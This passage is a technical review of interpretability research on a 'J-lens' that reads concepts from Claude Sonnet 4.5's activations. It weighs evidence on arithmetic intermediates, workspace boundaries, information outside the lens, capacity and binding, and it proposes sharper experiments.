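They then checked these depths without the lens. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first intermediate had that value, subtracted the average for 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. This changed the answer only around layer 71 (layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth). The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79 and for the final answer only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement convincing because the averages don't come from the lens. He adds that the graphs show only a sample of the layers, so the steps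 may be less sharply separated than they appear.

So the model does hold some numbers as intermediate results at the depths where the lens finds them. Swaps along the lens vectors of these numbers also work. On the same sum, Gurnee and colleagues made these swaps in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 21 for 63 | Top answer becomes 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 for 63 | Top answer becomes 70, which is 63 + 7 |
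| "doubled" for "tripled" | Top answer becomes 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Almost no effect |
| 7 for another number | The implied answer becomes more likely, but 49 stays first |

Swapping in 63 gives a different answer depending on which number it replaces, so the later layers must still be computing with 63. This is good evidence that number tokens can have usable lens vectors.

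The failures with 4 and 17 fit the idea that some arithmetic bypasses the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The numbers' presence in the prompt can't fully explain the failures. The number words in the sixteen-function experiment were also in the prompt, but so was France, and country swaps worked very well.

The arithmetic swaps may also have come too late, because Gurnee and colleagues applied them only in the upper half of the network. If attention had already carried information about 4 and 17 to the end of the prompt before those layers, changing the two numbers at their original positions would have had little effect, whichever directions represented them. Starting the swaps at successively lower layers would test this.

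Other evidence suggests that a number token's vector might capture only part of how the model represents the number. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine components that earlier work had found to be involved in addition. One component responds when a sum ends in 95. The lens shows that this component reads two groups of numbers, those ending in 5 and those whose last two digits are close to 95. If the model stores a number partly as a last digit and partly as an approximate size, circuits may use these parts separately. A swap between two number tokens could then transfer one part and miss another.

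To separate the two explanations, researchers could build a vector for each number word from averaged activations, without the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the intermediates of two-hop questions. Researchers would build each vector from three of the functions and test swaps on the fourth. If the swaps worked on the held-out function, the model would have a shared representation of numbers that the J-lens missed. If each function needed its own vector, specialised circuits would be the better explanation.

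A shared vector still wouldn't be enough to show that numbers are in the workspace, because the workspace is defined as containing what the model can report. The swap should also change the model's answer when someone asks which number it has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues report neither test on the number words.

### Features that the next layer amplifies more

A measurement of the model's weights also suggests that the lens vectors differ from the directions the model uses. Each layer contains an MLP block, the part that computes within a single token position. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next layer's block responds to a direction v of length one, compared with random directions u of the same length:

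gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(u)‖

A gain of 1 means the block responds to v no more strongly than to a typical random direction. The gain for lens vectors was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the output. The gain for the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout.

Gurnee and colleagues then measured the gain of sparse autoencoder features, sorted by how strongly their J-lens scores concentrate on a few tokens. The most concentrated 1% had the highest gain, while the least concentrated half had a gain close to 1. In the early workspace layers, the top 1% had a higher gain than the lens vectors. The researchers take this as evidence that the lens only partly captures the workspace. They suggest that these features may be closer to the true directions because they don't have to correspond to single tokens.

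The comparison is suggestive, but selection could explain some of the difference. The features are the top 1% of a large set, and the researchers don't describe a similar selection of lens vectors. Many tokens in the vocabulary are word fragments that don't name a concept, and their vectors could lower the typical gain even if the vector for "France" were accurate. Errors in the averaged Jacobian could also lower the gain, even for words that have their own token.

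The gain is only a rough guide, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because a block's response to a direction can depend on what else is in the activation. A fairer test would pair each feature with the lens vector of its highest-scoring token, then compare their gains and how well swaps along each direction work. If the features scored higher on both measures even for common single-token words, the lack of single-token names for some concepts would not be the only problem.

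### The noisy first third

The early layers raise a similar question on a larger scale. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and placed the start of the workspace at about layer 38, near where several statistics change.

They first compared how the lens vectors relate to one another at different layers. For each layer, one can make a table K of the similarities between every pair of lens vectors. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, then compares the tables from two layers:

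CKA = ⟨K₁,K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

Centring the tables first removes the average similarity. A CKA of 1 means the two layers arrange their lens vectors in the same way, apart from overall scale. Rotating all the vectors at one layer doesn't affect the result. The comparison showed three blocks of similar layers: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short one at the end. Gurnee and colleagues caution that some models change more gradually, and that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper.

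They also measured the excess kurtosis of the token scores at each layer. If s is a token's score, m the mean score and σ the standard deviation, then

excess kurtosis = average of ((s − m)/σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for scores that follow a bell curve, and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. If 100,000 tokens have bell-curve scores and ten of them move to 15 standard deviations above the mean, excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 4.7. On Sonnet 4.5, it was near zero through the first third of the network, rose around the start of the workspace and fell in the last few layers.

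The readouts also become more stable across neighboring token positions at around the same depth. In the early layers, the top token at one position was hardly more likely to recur nearby than if the positions had been randomly shuffled. In the middle layers it often recurred, as one would expect if the model represents a topic or task across several words.

Finally, the early lens vectors occupy few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to account for a given share of the variance among the lens vectors. This fraction is small in the early layers and rises sharply at the start of the workspace, where the vectors spread over most of the residual stream.

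All of these measurements depend on the lens, so they can't show by themselves that the early activations lack content. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the noise in the readouts comes from the model or the lens. Early layers may do low-level parsing before any workspace content has formed. They may also contain concepts in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't read, because so many layers lie between them and the output.

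The low dimensionality of the lens vectors could make the lens miss content. A token's score comes from the inner product of the activation with the token's lens vector, so any part of the activation at right angles to all the lens vectors has no effect on the ranking. If the lens vectors lay entirely within 5% of the dimensions, the activation could change in the other 95% without changing the ranking.

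*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* suggests why this would be worse in early layers. It shows that the strength with which the averaged Jacobian J passes on a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect at the top of the model. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the effect stays similar at later token positions, and ρ_c is high if it stays similar across contexts.

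The size factor compounds from layer to layer. Suppose two directions start equally strong, but one grows by 2% per layer and the other shrinks by 5%. The first would be about twice as strong as the second after ten layers and about 71 times as strong after 60, so a lens applied 60 layers before the output would show almost nothing of the second. According to the theory paper, this weighting isn't necessarily strong, especially near the output.

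A direction that shrinks in every context has little effect on the output, so leaving it out would be reasonable. A direction with strong effects that vary between contexts is a more serious problem, because its low ρ_c makes it look unimportant. The paper's example is an instruction such as "today is opposite day", which changes how the model should process everything that follows. Early layers might contain many such directions if later layers still have to interpret them in context, though the paper doesn't establish this for Claude.

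The R-lens offers a more direct check because it reads the same activations as the J-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes the R-lens's early-layer readouts as cleaner. If those readouts show the right concepts, the activations must have contained content that the J-lens missed. Cleaner readouts alone wouldn't prove this, because a lens could produce sensible-looking words that have nothing to do with the prompt.

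The J-lens can also miss information that a simpler lens picks up. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 small, including the early ones. On Sonnet 4.5, no lens gave meaningful readouts in the first third of the layers, so the GPT-2 result shows only that the J-lens can fail in this way.

### Blending two countries

To test whether something in the model changes around layer 38, Gurnee and colleagues gave it ambiguous words. The input to the first layer is an embedding, a vector that stands for the token. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

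e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied α from 0, which is pure B, to 1, which is pure A. At each layer they measured how far the activation h(α) had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

share(α) = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. This measurement uses only the model's activations, not lens vectors or token scores.

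In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly toward country A as α, the proportion of A in the blend, increased. A blend containing 30% of A gave an activation roughly 30% of the way to A. From about layer 38, the activation stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as α passed a threshold. Global workspace theory predicts a similar jump in the brain, called ignition, when one interpretation of an ambiguous input wins and enters the workspace.

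An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries or that half have settled on each. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous blends. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway up the model, the part of the activation along the two countries' lens vectors was close to one country or the other in most trials. The part outside the J-space still had many shares near 0.5, but by the middle of the workspace layers it had mostly settled on one country too.

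This makes it less likely that layer 38 is purely an artefact of the lens. The weights provide another clue. Near the start of the workspace, the directions MLP neurons write to interact unusually strongly with the next layer's attention weights, and this measurement doesn't use the lens either.

But the blending experiment shows when the model settles on a country, which isn't the same as when it first has content it could put into words. The early activations must have contained information about both countries, because they tracked the blend. For unblended inputs, the J-lens began to show the country's name after only a few layers. So early readouts can show at least some words that are in the text, and the open question is mainly about concepts the model has to infer.

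The change also begins well before layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α has to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width would be 0.8 if the share equalled α. It fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the model moves towards a choice over a fifth of its depth. The experiment used only single-token country names, the kind of concept for which the J-lens works best.

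A better test would use a concept that isn't in the text, such as the spider in "the animal that spins webs". Researchers could train a simple classifier on early activations to recognise "spider" from some clues, then test it on clues that share no words with those. They could then swap the spider for an ant along the classifier's direction and check whether the model changes its answer about the number of legs. If both steps worked at layer 20, the concept would already be there, and the J-lens would have missed it. If they began to work only near layer 38, the concept would probably form around there.

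### Where the workspace ends

Near the upper boundary, at about layer 92, the lens can read the layers, but it is unclear which of their contents belong to the workspace. In the last few layers, the readout changes from concepts to the model's next token. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 copied "crookedly" and thought about citrus fruits, the readout went from "orange" to "edly", the next piece of the copied word. Gurnee and colleagues call representations like "edly" motor representations, by analogy with the brain's commands to the muscles.

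This kind of change must happen in every model, because the J-lens becomes the model's own decoder at the final layer, so only the depth of the change has to be measured. The match between the readout and the next token rises slowly through the workspace layers and then jumps in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues placed the boundary near that jump, but they concede that the choice was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference between the layers on either side.

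One of their experiments suggests that the change in function starts earlier. They tested 63 items with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. Ablating the implied concept's lens vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the concept under both instructions. Ablating it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected how often the model named the concept when asked to, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when it was supposed to avoid it.

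The early workspace vector for "France" apparently helps the model determine what to avoid, while the late one mainly makes it more likely to output "France". Both come from layers in the range that Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace. These two roles are hardest to tell apart in their tests of verbal report. When the model is about to name the sport it has picked, "Soccer" is both the concept it is representing and the next word, so its high rank in a late layer could reflect either.

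Researchers could define the boundary by a causal test instead of the shape of a curve. They could ask the model to think of a fruit while it copies a sentence, and to name the fruit afterwards. They would swap "orange" for "lemon" at one layer at a time, only at the positions of the copied words. If a swap changed the fruit the model named, higher layers must still have been using the concept from those positions. The highest layer where a swap changed the answer would mark the end of the workspace for that task, even if the readout there already showed the next token.

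## Line lengths and passage languages: information the model uses outside the readout

A number can be missing from a J-lens readout because the lens reads it badly or because the model's current task doesn't make it appear there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment that keeps the text fixed and changes only the task. The same number appears in the readout for one task but not for another.

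### Wrapping a line and counting its characters

To continue a text with a fixed column width, a model has to break each line at about the right place, and for that it needs some record of how long the lines are. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven short passages of this kind. They asked it either to continue the passage, to report the length of a line in characters, or to give the first letter of that number. They then repeated each task with a swap at every position, which exchanged the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

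| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Breaks it at the same place |
| Report the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. So it must have information about line length while it wraps text, even though the readout contains no numbers.

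The first-letter task is useful because the model never outputs a number in it, whereas in the second task "46" could appear in the readout just because the model is about to write it. The first letter is a coarse measure, though, since F also fits any number in the fifties and S any number in the seventies. The swap isn't exact either, because the model answered 65 instead of 66, the counterpart of 46. In a similar counting task, the readout contained several neighbouring numbers, so the swap may move a cluster of estimates instead of a single value.

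The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the two lens vectors barely changes the activations when both are almost absent. The model would have broken the line in the same place even if its line-breaking circuit did respond to these vectors. A better test would add the "sixty" vector during wrapping, at the strength it has when the model reports a length of sixty, and check whether the lines get shorter.

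Even without the swap, the missing numbers wouldn't show that the model has no count, because the lens could read the length on the same passages once a question asked for it. The model apparently keeps the length in one form for wrapping lines and produces a second form, which the lens can read, when it has to report the number or compute with it.

### "Spanish" in every readout

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language is obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" across the tokens of the question:

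| Task | Answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

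For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model detected the switch by comparing that sentence with the language named in the readout, changing "Spanish" to "French" should have hidden the mismatch.

The language's name appeared in the readout at similar rates in all the tasks, so the swap had something to exchange even in the tasks where it had no effect. This experiment is therefore better evidence than the line-length one that the model can do a task without using the lens vector for a relevant concept. An auditor who sees "Spanish" in the readout while the model continues the passage can't infer that this vector is keeping the text in Spanish, and it probably isn't.

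The swap covered only the question, so the activations on the passage still contained the original "Spanish" vectors, and attention could carry information from there to the answer. The results therefore show only that the model doesn't rely on the vector at the question's tokens when it continues the text. A swap at every position, like the one in the line-length experiment, would show whether it relies on the vectors in the passage.

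Eight passages is also a small sample, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. But the answers followed the swap on essentially every trial in the first four tasks and hardly ever in the last two, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

### Using a property without its name

The model also uses information about grammar and style that the readout often doesn't name. Gurnee and colleagues put a question before a short text, asking the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. When the model was asked for the next word and it had to be an adjective, the model predicted "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When the question asked for the part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. The model also continued a passage in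 British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the question asked for it.

The readout can also indicate a property that the text doesn't have. In another test, the researchers told the model to imagine that a snippet of JavaScript was written in Python. They then compared the lens score for "python" with a probe. To build the probe, they took the difference between average activations on texts with and without the property, then removed the part that 25 lens vectors could express. They did this for four properties, including verb tense and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each.

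The instruction typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. For example, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout's ranking. So the model represents the text's actual tense in a way that an instruction to imagine another tense barely changes and that the lens doesn't reliably show.

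### How much of an activation the lens vectors explain

These cases would matter less if the J-space accounted for most of what the model represents, but its share of the variance is small wherever Gurnee and colleagues measured it:

| Decomposed vector | Lens vectors allowed | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations on ordinary text | About 25 | At most 10% |
| Concept vectors, from the prompt "Tell me about" a concept | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
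| Vectors for the intermediates of two-hop questions | 25 | 10–15% |

The figure for ordinary activations includes only the variance explained beyond what an equally large set of random directions would explain. A count of sparse autoencoder features gives a similar result. After excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, about 15% of features have J-lens scores concentrated on a few tokens at the layer where this share is highest.

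A small share of the variance can still have most of the effect on the answer. The swaps of J-space parts and remainders show this both when the model names an item it has thought of and when it answers two-hop questions:

| Vectors swapped | New item among the top five answers (naming) | New answer ranked first (two-hop) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
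| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers reset the concept's lens coordinates throughout the edited run to their values in an unedited run. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which suggests that later layers had used the remainder to recompute the concept and had written it along the lens vectors.

The two columns measure success differently, so the 5% and 28% figures don't show that the remainder matters more for reasoning than for report. Within each column, though, the J-space part does far better than the remainder.

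### How a tenth of the variance can decide the answer

Variance measures how much a part of the activation changes from one context to another. Its effect also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it. Suppose the J-space part has 7% of a vector's variance and the remainder has 93%, and a later layer multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1. Variance grows with the square of the multiplier, so the contributions to that layer's output are

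J-space part: 10² × 0.07 = 7.00

remainder: 1² × 0.93 = 0.93

The J-space part now accounts for about 88% of the variance in the output. The multiplier of 10 is close to the gain for lens vectors in the workspace layers. However, a real layer is nonlinear, so its response to one part can depend on the other.

The remainder may also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the question. For example, an activation about France can vary with the grammar of the sentence, the position in the line and the formatting of the document, which add variance but don't help the model name the capital.

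The naming test exaggerates the J-space part's importance in an ordinary run, because Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 7% of a vector's variance has √0.07, or 26%, of its length, while the remainder has 96%. Equal scaling therefore enlarges the J-space part 3.6 times relative to the remainder. If the J-space part had twelve times the remainder's effect per unit of length, it would have about three times the remainder's effect at their natural sizes. The comparison between 59% and 5% shows which directions the model responds to most strongly, but it doesn't measure how much each part normally contributes.

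### Reports of an implanted thought

The same researchers tested the two parts in a different kind of report. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message, the model said it detected lightning. The word didn't appear earlier in its response, so the vector didn't simply make "lightning" more likely everywhere.

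The J-space part of a concept vector produced nearly as many correct reports as the lens vector itself. The rest of the concept vector produced few, even at several times the strength, and almost none when the lens coordinates stayed fixed.

Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, may be part of the reason. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copied lens vectors most strongly and accurately. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in those layers didn't lower it. The remainder may go unreported partly because no comparable group of heads carries it from the user's message to the answer.

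The experiments support the claim that content in the J-space is much easier for the model to report than content outside it. Even with all heads working, though, the model reported the implanted concept in only about half of these trials. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic goes further than this evidence allows, writing that Claude, if asked what it is thinking about, "will tell you what's in the J-space".

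### Fourteen tasks with the J-space suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space in general by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer.

Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

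The researchers describe the damaged tasks as requiring flexible reasoning or recall, but these tasks also require the model to produce words that aren't in the prompt. In the spared tasks, it can pick from given options, copy from the passage or output a fixed label. Removing the directions for words might make words harder to produce as well as disrupting reasoning. Keeping the directions for the most likely next words doesn't protect a word the model will need ten tokens later.

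The trivia result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, since many trivia questions require only a single fact. The reproduction on small Qwen and Gemma models also found no selective loss of reasoning. The results on the fourteen tasks show that Sonnet 4.5 can do a good deal without its most active lens vectors, but they don't clearly establish what it can't do without them.

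### Concepts that Llama denies and an autoencoder names

Pranav Viswanath ran the implanted-thought test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and described the results, which haven't been peer reviewed, in comments on an online forum. When Viswanath injected only the remainder of a concept vector, the model named the concept in 0% of trials. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in free text, named it in about 100%.

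The NLA gave no false positives in four controls: no injection, random vectors inside the J-space, random vectors outside it, and mislabelled concepts. Viswanath also combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another. Llama's output named only the concept that supplied the J-space part, while the NLA's output named both.

The result for Llama's own reports agrees with Anthropic's on Claude, which is useful because it comes from a different model and researcher. The new claim is that the unreported content is still causal. Injecting the remainder raised the log-probability of the concept's token by 21 nats, multiplying its probability by about 1.3 billion.

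A model may still almost never say a word after this increase if the word was unlikely enough to begin with. A token with a log-probability of −30 has about one chance in ten trillion, and adding 21 nats brings it to −9, or about one chance in 8,000. The injection clearly affects the output, but the figure doesn't show that it changes what the model does or that the effect bypasses the J-space. To show a bypass, one would have to hold the lens coordinates fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues did on Claude.

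The NLA's success in naming the concept isn't very surprising, because the remainder contains most of a concept vector's variance and an NLA learns to describe whatever helps to reconstruct the whole activation. The result shows that the information can be read from the activation after someone has put it there, but not that Llama produces such unreportable concepts in normal use. Viswanath proposes testing natural activations next, including those from line counting.

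The exact split between 0% and 100% also depends on where one draws the J-space's boundary. Viswanath tried several sizes for the J-space part and used the ones with the cleanest results. The model's ability to report the concept increased smoothly as the J-space part grew, as one would expect if the boundary comes from the researcher's choice of how many lens vectors to allow.

Gurnee and colleagues do describe one case without injection. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to an NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before it had read the word "vodka", but an auditing agent found no specifically Russian tokens in the J-lens readouts at those early positions. However, the agent had readouts from only one layer, so such tokens might have appeared at another layer.

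It's also possible that the NLA made the claim up. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda writes that he isn't confident enough in NLAs to trust them as ground truth for cases like this one. Viswanath presents the injections as a response to that doubt, because the experimenter knows which concept was injected. The injections offer some reassurance by showing that an NLA can read a strong, artificial signal, but they don't show that its account of the Russian-speaking user is correct.

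### Automatic processing or workspace content the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that most of what lies outside the J-space belongs to automatic processing, such as parsing and text formatting. Line wrapping fits that description well, as do the autoencoder features for loop variables and page numbers. But the researchers also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. It would then be true by definition that the model does automatic tasks without the J-space, so no experiment could disprove it.

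A criterion for workspace membership that doesn't depend on the lens would be how many different operations can use the content, since Nanda expects a shared direction for concepts that many operations can use. The record of line length used for wrapping may pass between only two circuits, in which case it would be outside the workspace even if someone built a lens that could read it.

The remainder probably also contains concepts that many operations can use. Tchaikovsky is one example, and arithmetic provides a less obvious one. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers graphed how lens vectors influence one another from layer to layer and grouped everything else into remainder nodes. Most of the influence on the answer passed through those nodes.

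The graph contains "doubled" as a step in the calculation, but neither 2 nor 7 appears as a number. The researchers suggest that the model may combine "+7" into a single operation, much as it combines "×2" into doubling. If they are right, the lens shows the doubling and misses the addition simply because English has a common word for doubling and none for adding seven, and it would be odd to call only the addition automatic.

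The tests with fixed lens coordinates don't show how much of the remainder is of this kind. If a lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, holding its coordinate fixed blocks only part of any change along that direction, and the unblocked part might be too small to alter the answer. The drop from 28% to 6% would therefore occur if the remainder worked only by restoring the lens vectors, but it could also occur if the remainder contained the part of a true workspace direction that the lens vector misses.

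Concepts with names longer than one token would allow a sharper test, because the template lens supplies vectors for them that work in swaps. Researchers could split the template vector for "photosynthesis" into a J-space part and a remainder, as they did for concepts with single-token names. If the J-space part changed the model's answers and the remainder didn't, related tokens such as "plant" and "sunlight" would together be enough to represent the concept. If the remainder still changed the answers with those tokens' lens coordinates held fixed, it would contain content that the model uses in its reasoning but the J-lens can't express.

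## A list of eighty words: what a set of active tokens says about capacity and structure

If a model represents photosynthesis partly through the lens vectors for "plant" and "sunlight", it uses two vectors for one concept. A count of active vectors can therefore overstate how many concepts the model is representing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the number of active vectors at about 25, but a word-list experiment in the same paper suggests far fewer separate concepts.

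### Counting active vectors

To get the figure of 25, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with a sum of K lens vectors and kept raising K. Every extra vector improves the fit, but so does an extra vector from a large set of random directions, because a few of them point roughly the right way by chance. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on an equally large random set. They defined the occupancy as the K at which another lens vector improves the fit less than another random direction does. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

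| Vector added | Extra variance explained by a lens vector | Extra variance explained by a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.50% | 0.30% |
| 10th | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| 24th | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| 25th | 0.19% | 0.20% |

On Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero through the first third of the layers and then rose to a median of about 25, though it varied considerably between contexts.

This procedure misses a weakly active concept, because its vector improves the fit less than a random direction can by chance. It can also count one concept several times, since lens vectors for related tokens overlap and it may take several of them to approximate a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the vectors they grouped under "21" included "twent", "26" and "29". They think the procedure can pick such inexact matches while a concept is still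 forming.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, also suspect that the figure is too high. They note that people typically hold only three or four items in working memory. They think many of the 25 tokens may be redundant or describe different aspects of one object or scene, so the set is better understood as a single "state of mind".

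### Eighty unrelated words and eighty animals

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had seen so far were present at each comma. That number stayed flat as the list went on because older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at layer 79, so the total of about six came from combining layers.

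With lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words were present in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal names dominated it.

The counting rule helps explain how so many words could be present at once. Each layer's readout can contribute only its top 25 words, so 80 words need at least four layers with different lists. The workspace covers about 14 of the 25 layers the researchers examined, which allows up to 350 words. But the same rule applied to the unrelated lists, so it can't explain the difference between six words and nearly 80.

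Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model is representing the category "animal", which appears in the readout as the lens vectors of its members, rather than recalling 80 separate animals. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour filled the readout with colour words and pushed out most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of topic, rather than the passage of time, removed them.

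Next-word prediction could also explain much of this. At a comma in a list of animals, the next word will probably be an animal. The J-lens measures what an activation disposes the model to say now or later, so it should rank animal names highly even if the model has no other use for them. One could test this by ending the list, asking something else about it, such as whether it is in alphabetical order, and reading the lens on the question. If animals the model had not read still ranked high there, next-word prediction would be a poor explanation.

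On either explanation, a high-ranking token is weak evidence that the model is representing that particular thing. Someone who saw "submarine" after "shark" could reasonably infer that the model was representing something to do with the sea, but not submarines specifically. The readout also ranks words the model hasn't read alongside words from the list, so a reader couldn't tell from the ranking whether "whale" had appeared. The model presumably still could, because attention gives it access to the earlier text.

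For the same reason, the six unrelated words aren't comparable to a human memory span. A person who loses a word from working memory may not be able to get it back, while the model can retrieve it from an earlier position when needed. The experiment also measured what was active while the model read a list, not the most it could hold if a task required it.

### Two tasks at once

In a more demanding test of capacity, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other topics. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared in the readout at the same token. At tokens where one topic was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that measured the second topic on a separate prompt.

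Fruit and arithmetic appeared together at the same token much less often. When the second task was to work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the computed answer did so only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the arithmetic to do.

The amount the model can hold at one position seems to depend on what it is doing with the content. It can easily hold two topics at once, but a calculation tends to displace a topic. Dehaene and Naccache interpret this interference as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

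Readers can interpret the mixed list of fruits and animals because they already know which words belong to which topic. If the instruction had been to think about the fruits Ann likes and the fruits Ben likes, the readout might have been a single list of fruits that didn't show who liked which.

### "Spider", "legs" and "eight"

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" fits both the thought that a spider has eight legs and the question of how many legs eight spiders have, whose answer is 64.

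Even opposite statements can have the same list. Suppose a model reads either "Spain beat Italy" or "Italy beat Spain", and that its activation at the full stop is

h = 2 · v_Spain + 2 · v_Italy + 1 · v_win + remainder

A sum is the same in any order, so the part made of lens vectors could be identical for both sentences. The model can output the winner's name in each case, so its activations must differ somewhere. The difference could be in the remainder, at other token positions, or in the weights on the lens vectors, for instance if the winner had 2.4 and the loser 1.6. But a reader who saw "Spain" ranked above "Italy" couldn't tell whether Spain had won or had just appeared more recently in the text.

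Looking at readouts from several positions can help identify a relation. In "Spain beat Italy", the readout at "Spain" can't reflect the result, which comes later, but a word like "defeat" might appear at "Italy", once the model has processed the whole sentence. A full grid of readouts can therefore contain clues about a relation that no single list contains, though the reader still has to put them together.

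The arithmetic swaps show that a concept's role affects the model's answer. Swapping in the same token, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced. The layer at which the token appears may indicate how the model will use it next, but a reader would already need to know the calculation to tell.

Dehaene and Naccache see a possible link between the J-space and human symbolic thought. A few tokens usually score far above the rest, as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. But they describe human thought as combining symbols into complex structures, and sharply peaked scores are not evidence that a model does this. A model could have discrete symbols for "Spain", "Italy" and "win" and still represent their relation in a way the lens can't detect.

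### How models keep track of who has what

Researchers call the problem of connecting an entity with its attributes binding. A typical test gives a model a text such as "Ann has the pie and Ben has the jam" and asks what Ben has. One hypothesis is that the model adds the same tag to both members of a pair. If b₀ and b₁ are the tags, then

Ann: v_Ann + b₀, pie: v_pie + b₀

Ben: v_Ben + b₁, jam: v_jam + b₁

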